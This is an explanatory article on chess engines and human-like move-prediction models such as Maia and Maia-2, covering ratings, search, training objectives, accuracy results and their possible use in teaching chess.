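# Chess engines trained to play like humans, and their use in teaching what superhuman engines know

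## Chess engines, ratings and the two models a teacher needs

A chess engine is a program that analyzes chess positions and chooses moves. The strongest engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, play far better than any person, and players of every level use them to check their games and look for improvements. These engines can show a learner the best move in almost any position, but the learner may be unable to use it. Since 2020 researchers have also built human-move models, which are neural networks that predict the move a person of a given strength will play, whether or not it is good. The best known is Maia, and its developers hope it will become the basis of a teaching tool.

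A game that Lichess, a free online chess site, prints as a sample of its public database illustrates the difficulty. The sample includes Stockfish's evaluation after each move. At move 11 Black, rated 2000, has an advantage of about three pawns, normally enough to win. Black pushes a pawn to h6, attacking a white bishop, which retreats to h4. The evaluation stays at three pawns. But the bishop no longer guards f4, so a black knight can move there, attack White's queen and threaten a capture on g2 that would check the king and attack the bishop. Black moves a bishop to a6 instead, and the advantage shrinks to about a tenth of a pawn.

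If Black had copied the pawn push from an engine, the advice would have been sound but almost useless one move later. Black had only 23 seconds left, so haste may explain some of the mistake, but a club player with plenty of time can fail in the same way. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes it as standard practice for people to take an engine's move as a recommendation and then find that they cannot follow it up. The paper presents this as common knowledge among chess players and gives no figure. Microsoft's *Project Maia* page makes a similar point about beginners, for whom an advanced move may be dangerous because they may not understand the position it leads to.

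### Ratings

A rating estimates a player's strength from results alone, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) uses a table for official games in which a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The usual rule of thumb rounds this to 75%. A 400-point lead gives 0.92.

After each game, a rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). The constant K is 20 for most established adult players below 2400. A player rated 1600 who beats one rated 1800 gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, while the stronger player would have gained about 5 for winning.

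Lichess uses a newer system called Glicko-2. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, new players start at 1500 and the median stays close to that number. Each player has a separate rating for each speed of game. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gave the mean as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Lichess ratings often run higher than official ones, and no simple conversion exists, because the two systems use different formulas and different pools of players. These differences matter when reading the research, most of which uses Lichess games. Hamade and colleagues estimate that an "1100 player" in these studies is at roughly the 20th percentile of Lichess players. Such a player has no counterpart on the official list, because FIDE does not publish ratings below 1400. Researchers usually sort players into rating bands,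 groups with similar ratings such as 1100 to 1199.

Chess engines are too strong to rate on the human scale. Some engine rating lists put Stockfish 15.1 above 4000, but those lists rank programs against other programs. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of wins and draws before it could be rated against humans.

### How Stockfish chooses a move

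Stockfish combines an evaluation, which assigns a number to a position, with a search, which examines possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The basic form of search is minimax. The program tries each of its moves, then each reply, and so on to some depth, and evaluates the final positions. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest evaluation and Black the move with the lowest. Programmers count depth in plies, or moves by one side, so finding a checkmate in five moves takes nine plies.

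A full search soon becomes impossible as depth increases. With 30 legal moves in each position, ten plies lead to 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, final positions. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, but at that rate searching them all would still take about two weeks. Stockfish therefore prunes its search with a method called alpha-beta, which discards branches that provably cannot affect the choice of move. Other rules discard or shorten branches that merely look unpromising, and still others extend the search after forcing moves such as checks. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considers on average only about 1.5 moves per ply. Since 1.5⁵⁰ is about 640 million, the fastest hardware could reach a nominal depth of 50 in a second or two. Because of this pruning, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would have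 found at a lower depth.

Stockfish now evaluates positions entirely with a neural network, so older accounts of its evaluation are out of date. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described a set of rules from human experts that gave values to the pieces and their placement. Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of these handcrafted rules. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from Leela, Stockfish's main rival.

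### How AlphaZero and Leela choose a move

Leela descends from AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which is built around one neural network with two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability. The value estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

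Both outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The program runs many simulations, each following a line of moves from the current position to the edge of what the program has explored. At every step it favors moves that have a high policy probability, that have led to good values in earlier simulations, and that it has tried less often. Moves that keep producing good values collect more visits. At the end the program either plays the most visited move or picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits.

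AlphaZero began with random play and the rules of chess, and learned from games against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second term pulls the policy p towards π, the distribution of visits that the search produced. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small. Most of the progress comes from the second term, because search finds better moves than the raw policy does. Training copies those moves into the policy, and the next search starts from a better policy.

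A selective search can play well while examining far fewer positions. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, and won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics later disputed the conditions of the match. There is less to dispute about Leela, which volunteers developed in the open along the same lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's policy gives the initial ranking of moves to explore, and its value forecasts the result from each position that the search reaches. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 rating points to Leela's strength. Leela then beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout, the TCEC Cup 11, and won two further events of around 40 engines each. Most observers still regard Stockfish as the strongest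 engine overall.

The policy is very strong even without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, mention a Lichess program that played from Leela's policy alone and reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid, far beyond most amateurs. A single pass through a network can therefore produce strong moves, and Maia's designers took advantage of this when they kept the network and trained its policy to predict human moves.

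### From an evaluation to a chance of winning

Engines traditionally report evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit is awkward for people, because the same number of centipawns can matter enormously or hardly at all. Lichess therefore converts Stockfish's figure into a percentage, with a curve based on games between players rated 2300:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

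By this formula, losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 25%. Losing the same amount from a lead of 1,000 lowers it only from about 98% to 93%.

The value of a one-pawn advantage depends on who is playing. On Lichess's curve it is worth about 59%. Stockfish's developers scale their evaluation so that one pawn means a 50% chance of an outright win against an equally strong opponent, and zero means an almost certain draw. The two percentages also measure slightly different things, since Lichess's curve starts from 50% in an equal position and doesn't count draws separately. AlphaZero's value doesn't separate draws either, because it treats each one as half a win. Leela's networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019. A sample line of output in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020)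 gives 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, which makes an expected score of 55.7%.

Any of these scales can be used to measure how bad a mistake is. The win-probability loss of a move is the mover's chance of winning before the move minus the chance after it, with a strong engine evaluating both positions. A perfect move only preserves the chance the position already offered, so its loss is zero, and no move can do better. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a loss of 10 percentage points or more as a blunder. In the game above, on Lichess's scale, Black's pawn push lost about 1 point and the bishop move that followed lost 24. The same player made both moves, seconds apart. The evaluations measure both losses precisely, but they don't indicate that this player would find a good move the first time and not the second. Lichess also warns, in its explanation of the scale, that Stockfish can evaluate whether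 a move is sound but not how hard it is to find.

### The domain model and the student model

Designers of tutoring software have long separated these two kinds of information. The domain model contains the knowledge of the subject that the system needs to solve problems and judge answers. The student model represents what a particular learner understands or is likely to do next.

In subtraction, for example, the domain model gives 35 as the answer to 52 − 17. Some children always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, and a student model for such a child predicts the answer 45. A program can mark 45 as wrong using the domain model alone, but adding the student model lets it identify the habit behind the error and choose a next problem that exposes it.

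A superhuman engine is an excellent domain model for chess, but it is not designed to be a student model. It does not take the learner's rating as an input. Leela's policy gives every move a probability, but training fits those probabilities to Leela's own search, so they need not resemble a person's choices. Minimax assumes that every later move, including the learner's, will be the best one available.

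That assumption can change the advice. Suppose Black's pawn push leads to a 75% chance of winning if Black finds the right follow-up and 51% if not, roughly the figures from the game. Suppose also that some quieter move, invented here, gives a steady 65% with no difficult decisions afterwards. If Black finds the follow-up with probability q, the pawn push is worth 75q + 51(1 − q), which exceeds 65 only when q is above about 58%. An engine ranks the pawn push first for everybody, because it in effect sets q to 1. It supplies the 75, the 51 and the 65. An estimate of q for this player has to come from a student model. (The percentages themselves come from games between 2300-rated players, so a careful teacher would adjust those to the learner too.)

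A student model may not improve teaching by much. People have learned for centuries from chess books, which have no model of the reader beyond a label such as "beginner" or "club player". A good coach, however, spends much of a lesson finding out what the pupil is missing. The most direct way to test how much a student model adds to a superhuman engine would be to give two groups of learners the same engine, use a student model to choose the material for one group, and compare how both groups play in new positions. Predicting moves accurately is an easier test, because it is possible to predict a mistake without knowing how to correct it.

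### Why chess suits the question

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because it meets three conditions that are rarely found together. Machines have been superhuman at it since 2005 at the latest, so the domain model is not the weak point. Ratings measure skill accurately from near-beginner to world champion. And people leave a detailed record of their decisions. By the end of June 2026 Lichess had published 7.9 billion standard rated games, 86 million of them from that month, with both players' ratings and, since April 2017, the time on each player's clock. About 6% of the games include Stockfish's evaluations, so for several hundred million games a researcher can see both what a person played and how much the move worsened their position. Lichess also publishes about six million puzzles, and rates how hard each one is for people by treating every attempt as a game between the person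 and the puzzle.

Most of the games in the database are fast ones, in which players often move on instinct or in a hurry, so a model trained on them may describe slower, more careful play less well. The database also records moves but not the reasons for them. Two players can make the same mistake but need different lessons, because one overlooked a capture and the other misjudged the endgame that would follow.

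## Training an engine on human games: the first Maia

Maia started this line of research in 2020. Later models predict human moves better, but researchers still compare them with Maia, and most of these models keep its basic method of training a network on games between people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tried a simpler approach, using the weakened engines that chess sites already offered as opponents. An engine of roughly the right strength might already choose the moves that a person of that strength would. Many players doubted this, but there seemed to be no measurements either way.

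### Weakened engines

The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many plies ahead it searches. Lichess did this with Stockfish for its "Play with the computer" feature, which had eight levels. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with depth limits from 1 to 15, on positions from human games. They measured each version's move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which it chose the move the person had played. The positions came in nine sets, one for each rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999.

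The 15 versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the moves. Every version was more accurate on strong players than on weak ones, even the version that looked only one ply ahead. The deepest searches gave the best predictions for players of almost every level, so the best version for predicting an 1100-rated player was one that plays far better than that player. However, depth 1 was more accurate than depth 5, and depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy, although they differ considerably in strength.

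Leela can also be weakened by using copies of the network saved during its self-play training, which range from very weak to superhuman. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight of them. The strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, while Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that the weakest matched under 20%. But each copy's accuracy was nearly the same for all nine rating bands. One of the stronger copies matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

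These failures make sense because two players can have the same rating and still go wrong in different positions. Suppose a person and a weakened engine each blunder in 10 of the same 100 positions. They are equally prone to error, but if their blunders are unrelated, they will both blunder in only about one position, and even there they may choose different bad moves. Their blunders are likely to differ because a shallow search finds nearly every tactic within its few plies and nothing beyond them, while a club player may overlook a capture on the very next move and later play a ten-ply combination from memory.

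This also suggests why weakening an engine tends to make its predictions worse. Weak players often find the best move, such as an obvious recapture, and a strong engine matches them there. A weakened engine misses some of those moves and gains few correct predictions elsewhere, because its new mistakes are seldom the ones the player makes. The University of Toronto CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, likened the play of the shallow versions to normal Stockfish with a lot of added noise.

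Even very strong engines often choose different moves. Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest version of Leela chose the same move in only 47% of the test positions. Some of these differences are harmless, since many positions have several good moves.

Two later papers qualify these results. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on somewhat slower games and a wider range of players. Stockfish again matched the strongest players best, but Leela's accuracy, flat in the earlier test, rose from about 40% for the weakest group of players to about 48% for the strongest. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) explains that Stockfish's built-in strength setting compares several candidate moves at shallow depth and then adds a random bias that can favor a worse one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested depth limits, not this setting.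 Random errors seem even less likely to match a person's, but their experiment does not measure that.

### How Maia learns and predicts

Networks had already learned to predict human moves in other games. Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained one on professional Go games in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), and it predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. They then used the network as a strong player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg instead wanted to predict the moves of ordinary players, including their mistakes, separately at each skill level.

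They kept AlphaZero's type of network and changed what the policy learns. The move that the person played takes the place of π, the search's distribution of visits. This new target puts all its weight on one move, m, so the term −π · log p shrinks to −log p(m). For a single position, the quantity that training reduces is then, in essence:

l = −log p(m) + (z − v)²

The second term is the same as AlphaZero's. If the network gave the person's move a probability of 40%, the first term is 0.92, and if it gave the move only 5%, the term is 3.0. Over many positions, the network minimizes this policy term by giving each move a probability equal to the share of players who choose it. The term doesn't reward good chess, so if 60% of players in a position castle and 40% push a pawn, the ideal policy is 60% and 40%, even if the pawn push loses a piece.

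There are nine Maias, one for each rating band. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games in which both players belonged to its band, with 4 million games each from 2017, 2018 and 2019. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength in the same number of self-play games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out games with a minute or less per player, and cut off the remaining games once either player had under 30 seconds left. Each network trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 1,024 positions, or about 410 million examples including repeats.

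The network is small, with six blocks of two convolutional layers each. These layers update the information about each square using the squares around it. A much bigger network, with four times as many blocks and five times as many channels per layer, predicted only slightly better and took far more computation to run. The output has a slot for each combination of a starting square and one of 73 kinds of move, and the program ignores the slots for illegal moves.

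To predict a move, the program gives the network the current position and the 12 plies that led to it, then takes the move with the highest probability, without any search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding even ten simulations of tree search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while including the recent moves raised it by about 3. Search may reduce accuracy because it favours moves that work out well, which people often miss. Later work disputed both findings, and Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got slightly better predictions from Maia with a light, carefully tuned search.

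### How well the nine Maias predict

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested the engines on games from December 2019, a month they had kept out of training. They drew 10,000 games for each band and removed the first ten plies of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, which can be close to random. This left about 500,000 positions per band. They used the same nine sets for Stockfish, Leela and Maia, so the accuracies are directly comparable.

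| Model | Band it predicts best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early copy (1000) | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, later copy (2700) | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, strongest copy (3200) | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
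| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

(The numbers after Leela's name come from the project's internal scale and are not comparable with Lichess ratings.)

Each Maia model is most accurate at predicting the moves of players near the rating band it trained on, usually one band above, and its accuracy falls off on both sides. A student model needs this pattern, and neither Stockfish nor Leela showed it. For players rated 1100 to 1999, every Maia also predicted moves more accurately than every version of either engine. The lowest Maia accuracy in that range was 46%, for Maia 1900 on 1100-rated players.

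The retest by Tang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much of this advantage depends on training at the right level. In the weakest group of players, the best Leela matched about 40% of moves, Maia 1900 matched 48.5% and Maia 1100 matched 51.5%. About three quarters of Maia 1100's improvement over Leela thus came from training on human games of any level, and the rest from training on games by players of the right level. The level mattered much more in the strongest group, where Maia 1100 matched 45.9% of moves, fewer than Leela's 48.7%, and Maia 1900 matched 53.2%.

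The nine Maia models often predict the same move, even when their ratings are far apart. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared five of them and found that neighbors, such as Maia 1100 and Maia 1300, chose the same most likely move in 77% to 79% of positions. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 still agreed in 65%, although a player rated 800 points higher would win almost every game. The differences that decide games are concentrated in the other 35%. They are hard to trace from one level to the next because the nine networks were trained separately, and their predictions can jump back and forth as the rating rises.

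CSSLab draws a stronger conclusion from the peaks, that there is such a thing as an "1100-rated style". If weaker players differed from stronger ones only by blundering at random more often, nobody could predict those blunders. The best guess would then be the same good move at every level, and a single model would predict best in every band. Instead, the best model changes with the band, so at least some of the errors must be systematic. I see no flaw in the main step of this argument, but the size of the peaks may overstate the difference in style. Players at different levels reach different kinds of positions, and each Maia was trained on more of the kinds that are common in its own band.

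Maia's ability to predict blunders is direct evidence that some human errors are systematic. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen open to capture for nothing, Maia's first choice is that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at over 30, so a random guess would be right only a few percent of the time. Both Maia and Leela still predict good moves more accurately than bad ones. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, the Lichess announcement by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, gives an example of an error that fades with skill. The Maias predict a tempting but wrong pawn move to b6 up to a rating of around 1500, but not beyond.

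Maia predicts individual moves well, but it does not play at the same strength as the people it learned from. The announcement compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. If 40% of them find the right move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes, the right move is the most popular one, so Maia always plays it, while a typical player finds it only 40% of the time. At the top of the range, however, Jacob and colleagues judged from the Lichess bots' ratings that Maia 1900 plays clearly below the level of 1900-rated players, except in very fast games. They suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, which a network without search has trouble imitating.

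### Why accuracy cannot approach 100%

An accuracy of 53% sounds low for a model that has seen millions of games, but much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Most positions occur only once, players with the same rating have different styles, and even the same person may choose differently on seeing a position again. A program that must name one move can do no better than to name the most popular one. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore the average, over all positions, of

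max P(m | what the model knows)

where the maximum is over the legal moves m. In the position where 60% of players castle and 40% push a pawn, a perfect model is right 60% of the time. In the committee example it is right 40% of the time. More information can raise this limit. If the model knew that a particular player nearly always castles, it could do better than 60% for that player.

Nobody knows exactly where the limit on accuracy lies. Monroe and colleagues separate the error into a part caused by players' inconsistency and a part that a better model could remove. They argue that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so accuracy at low and middle levels appears to level off at around 50%. They argue that strong players are more consistent but have reasons that are harder to learn, which leaves more room for improvement. The paper's results fit this account, since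 larger networks helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones.

Earlier signs of a limit have proved misleading, though. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found that doubling the size of their network barely helped, which they attributed to the limited supply of human games. A smaller network with a better design has since overtaken theirs. The best move-prediction accuracy on the same test set is now 57.1%, against 51.6% for Maia, a modest gain for six years of work. Research on Go suggests that figures in the fifties are respectable. Maddison and colleagues reported 55% accuracy at predicting experts' moves, which equaled that of a strong amateur ranked 6 dan.

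Accuracy also measures only how often a model's top move matches the one played, so it leaves out the probabilities the model gives to other moves. If three moves are equally popular, a model that gives each a probability of one third scores no better than one that gives the first a probability of 100%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the measure for not accounting for the natural variation in people's choices. The full set of probabilities may be more useful to a teacher than the top move, because a mistake that 30% of pupils make deserves attention even though most avoid it.

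### Predicting blunders

A teacher may also want to know whether a pupil is about to blunder, whatever the move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict this from the position before the player moves. They had tried to use the Maias, but the specialized networks did far better. The threshold for a blunder was the usual drop of 10 percentage points in the player's chance of winning. To convert Stockfish's evaluations into chances of winning, they rounded each one to a tenth of a pawn and took the share of players who won from positions with that evaluation.

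The data came from Lichess games with Stockfish evaluations, again excluding the fastest games and moves made in time trouble. Games from April 2017 to September 2019 supplied 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves for training. The test set, from October 2019, had 9 million of each, so random guessing would score 50%. One version of the task gave the models only the board, while the other added the players' ratings, the time each had left and Stockfish's evaluation of the position.

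| Model | Board only | With added information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the best of several standard methods. It trained on only 3 million moves, which may partly explain its deficit. The added information helped every model, but the table does not show how much of the improvement came from knowing the player. Stockfish's evaluation alone rules out some blunders, because a player with a 5% chance of winning cannot lose 10 percentage points.

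With an accuracy of 71.7% on a balanced test, the network would also raise many false alarms in a real game, where most moves are not blunders. If one move in ten were a blunder and the network were right 72% of the time on both blunders and other moves, only about 22% of its warnings would come before a blunder.

Blunders are easier to predict for groups than for individuals, because averaging over many players removes some of the noise. In a second experiment, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took positions that had occurred more than ten times and tested whether networks could predict if over 10% of the players who faced each one had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time on a balanced test. However, the positions came almost entirely from openings and endgames, because middlegame positions seldom recur.

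An earlier study helps to separate the difficulty of a position from the skill of the player. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used endings with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely. A blunder there is any move that turns a theoretical win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is b/n, the chance that a random move is a blunder. A simple formula describes how often people actually err:

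blunder rate = b / (c(n − b) + b)

In the formula, each sound move is c times as likely as each blunder. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for online amateurs and 100 for elite tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite players.

On a balanced test with online games, the blunder potential alone predicted blunders with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the players' ratings alone and 53% for the time left alone. Adding either ratings or time to a model that already had a fuller description of the position's difficulty did not improve it. In an online quiz, 720 volunteers saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, and the model was right 79% of the time.

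A player's rating predicted blunders better when the position stayed the same. For 25 endings that recurred often enough to study separately, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy on average. Stronger players usually blundered less often in a given ending, but in some common endings skill made almost no difference, and in a few the stronger players blundered more often.

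## One model for all levels: Maia-2 and Maia-3

Each of the nine Maias describes one level, but a teacher also needs to know what changes between levels. Anderson and colleagues compared the networks for this purpose, noting that a tempting pawn move to b6 drops out of the predictions at around 1500. Such comparisons only make sense if the predictions change in an orderly way as the rating rises, and often they don't. When Tang and colleagues gave the Maias a mate-in-one puzzle rated 1500, Maia 1100 found the mate but Maia 1700 missed it. Typical players are very unlikely to lose the ability to see this mate while gaining 600 points.

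The likely cause is that the nine networks learned separately, from different games, so each has its own errors. Suppose the share of players who find some move really rises by 2 percentage points per band, and each network's estimate is typically off by 5. The difference between two neighboring networks' estimates would then typically be off by about 7 points, and the estimate would rise in only about 61% of the steps from one band to the next. A single network that takes the rating as an input also makes errors, but it tends to misjudge a given position in the same direction at every rating, and this shared error largely cancels when a teacher compares two levels. Tang and colleagues used this design, called skill conditioning, for Maia-2, the successor to the nine Maias.

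### How Maia-2 combines the board and the ratings

Maia-2 sorts players into 11 rating bands: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points each, and 2000 or above. The network represents each band with an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers. It looks up one embedding for the player to move and another for the opponent. The earlier Maias had no information about the opponent.

The model receives the board separately, as 18 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Twelve show where each type of piece stands, one shows whose turn it is, and the rest record castling rights and possible en passant captures. A residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, turns these grids into eight new ones called feature maps. Each map contains one number per square and represents some pattern that proved useful in training. The network hasn't used the ratings at this stage, so the maps are the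 same for a beginner and a master.

The ratings come in at the next stage, which uses attention, a method that lets each feature map draw information from the others. One unit of attention, called a head, calculates:

Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*

h = softmax(Q* Kᵀ / √d) V

The network calculates three tables, Q, K and V, from the feature maps. Each table has one row per map, and the rows are called queries, keys and values respectively. The embeddings of the player to move and the opponent are e_a and e_o, and ⊕ joins them end to end into a list of 256 numbers. The learned table W* converts this list into d numbers, where d is the length of a query (64 in Maia-2). The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and h is the resulting weighted average of the values.

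A little algebra shows what the ratings do. Write s for the shift (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*, which is the same for every query. Leaving out the division by √d, the score that map i gives to map j is then

(q_i + s) · k_j = q_i · k_j + s · k_j

The last term does not depend on i, so the ratings give each map a single bonus or penalty throughout the head. Its size also depends on the board, because the keys do. Suppose a head weighs only two maps, one of which marks undefended pieces, and their scores are equal before any bonus or penalty. Each gets a weight of 50%. If the undefended-pieces map gets a bonus of 1 for a strong player, its weight rises to 73%, and if it gets a penalty of 1 for a weak player, its weight falls to 27%. Real feature maps rarely have such a clear meaning. Maia-2 has two blocks of attention with 16 heads each.

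The network has three outputs: a policy and a value like Maia's, and an auxiliary output. The auxiliary output predicts the legal moves and some details of the person's move, such as which piece moved, what it captured and whether it gave check. It serves only to improve training, by making the network represent the rules and the parts of a move explicitly.

Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Lichess games, or about 9 billion positions. They used only rapid games, because a rapid rating of 1800 on Lichess indicates a much weaker player than a blitz rating of 1800. Games between players of very different strength are rare, so to keep evenly matched games from dominating the training, they kept at most 20 games for each pairing of rating bands from every 20,000 games.

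### Measuring coherence

Tang and colleagues define two measures of coherence, meaning how smoothly a model's predictions for a position change as the rating rises. A position is monotonic for a model if the predicted probability of the best move rises at every step up in rating. It is transitional if the model's top prediction is a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every higher rating. In the invented examples below, each cell gives the probability of the best move, then that of the most popular mistake, both in percent.

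| Position | 1100 | 1300 | 1500 | 1700 | 1900 | Monotonic? | Transitional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 50 | 28 / 45 | 37 / 40 | 46 / 33 | 55 / 25 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 30 / 45 | 26 / 44 | 41 / 43 | 47 / 35 | 60 / 25 | No | Yes |
| C | 60 / 20 | 65 / 18 | 70 / 15 | 74 / 12 | 80 / 10 | Yes | No |
| D | 40 / 35 | 20 / 50 | 45 / 30 | 25 / 45 | 50 / 30 | No | No |

Position A is ideal for a teacher, who could say that players usually start to find the move between 1500 and 1700. The same is true of position B, despite a small dip at 1300. In position C even the weakest players usually find the move, so there is no transition. The predictions for position D fluctuate, much like the old Maias' predictions for the checkmate puzzle. Maia-2's predictions for that puzzle resembled those for position A. The probability of the mate rose steadily from 22% at 1100 to 45% at 1900, and the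 mate became the most likely move at 1500.

On a sample of at least 100,000 positions, the nine Maias' predictions were monotonic in about 1% of positions and Maia-2's in 27%. The difference was about the same for weak, intermediate and strong players. The share of transitional positions rose much less, from about 17% to 22%, and most of that gain came in games between weaker players, where the share rose from 13% to 23%. No model could score near 100% on the transitional measure, because some positions have a move that everyone finds and others have one that hardly anyone finds.

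Even with Maia-2, nearly three quarters of positions are not monotonic, partly because the test is so strict. Nine levels have eight steps between them, and a fall at any step is enough to fail. If the steps were independent, Maia-2's rate of 27% would mean that the probability rises in about 85% of steps. The old Maias' rate would mean about 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The test also counts a drop of 0.1 percentage points the same as a drop of 20. In a position where nearly everyone recaptures a queen, the probabilities might run 98.1%, 98.4%, 98.3%, and the position would fail because of a drop too small to matter for teaching.

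Some positions should fail the monotonicity test, because people do not always choose the correct move more often as their rating rises. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied solved endgames and found a few in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Half-learned rules could produce this pattern. A beginner might take a free pawn, an intermediate player might decline it for fear of a trap, and a strong player might check that there is no trap and take it. Also, when two moves are almost equally good and Stockfish rates one slightly higher, stronger players may choose the other more often without playing any worse.

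So the right figure for coherence is probably above 27% and certainly below 100%. Nobody has measured it, but researchers could count it directly in opening positions that thousands of people at each level have faced. Perfect coherence would be easy to fake. A program could mix Maia 1100's probabilities with Stockfish's choice and give Stockfish more weight as the rating rises. Its probability for the best move would go up at every step in essentially every position, but it would be worthless as a description of how people improve. Coherence is therefore only meaningful in a model that also predicts accurately. Tang and colleagues designed Maia-2 to encourage coherence without enforcing it, because they feared that enforcing it would hide real differences between levels.

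### Accuracy, and where it comes from

Maia-2 is somewhat more accurate than the nine Maias. Tang and colleagues compared them on 106,740 positions from December 2019, the month McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had used for testing. They averaged the results across three groups of players, divided by rapid rating. Maia-2 matched 53.25% of the players' moves, compared with 51.39% for Maia 1500, the best single Maia.

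This comparison is a little unfair to the old models, since no one would use Maia 1500 to predict the moves of players at every level. The table instead uses the best of Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900 for each group. It also includes a version of Maia-2 trained only on the data available to the first Maias.

| Players' rating | Best of three Maias | Maia-2, older data only | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.48% | 51.51% | 51.72% |
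| 1600 to 1999 | 52.61% | 53.54% | 54.15% |
| 2000 and above | 53.20% | 53.16% | 53.87% |
| Average | 52.43% | 52.74% | 53.25% |

Measured against the best-suited Maia, the advantage shrinks from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8. Tang and colleagues credit 73% of the 1.9 points to the new design and the rest to the additional games. Of the 0.8 points, the design contributes only 0.3 and the additional games 0.5. A single network is thus slightly more accurate, with a quarter of the parameters of the nine Maias combined, but its main advantage is coherence.

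The gain looks larger in perplexity, which is based on the probability the model gave to the move the person played. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2's perplexity is 4.07, compared with 4.67 for Maia 1900, the best of the old models. The typical probability of the move played (the geometric mean) therefore rose from about 21% to 25%. Maia 1900 had a lower perplexity than Maia 1100 even for the weakest players, even though Maia 1100 predicts their moves correctly more often. The two measures can evidently rank models differently, although the test sets also differed.

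Maia-2 gave the moves people played a higher probability than Maia 1900 did, and the gap was largest for mistakes and blunders, as a teacher would hope. However, Maia 1900 was the baseline for players of all levels. A model of 1900-rated players should give an 1100-rated player's blunders a low probability, so some of Maia-2's advantage comes from using the player's own rating.

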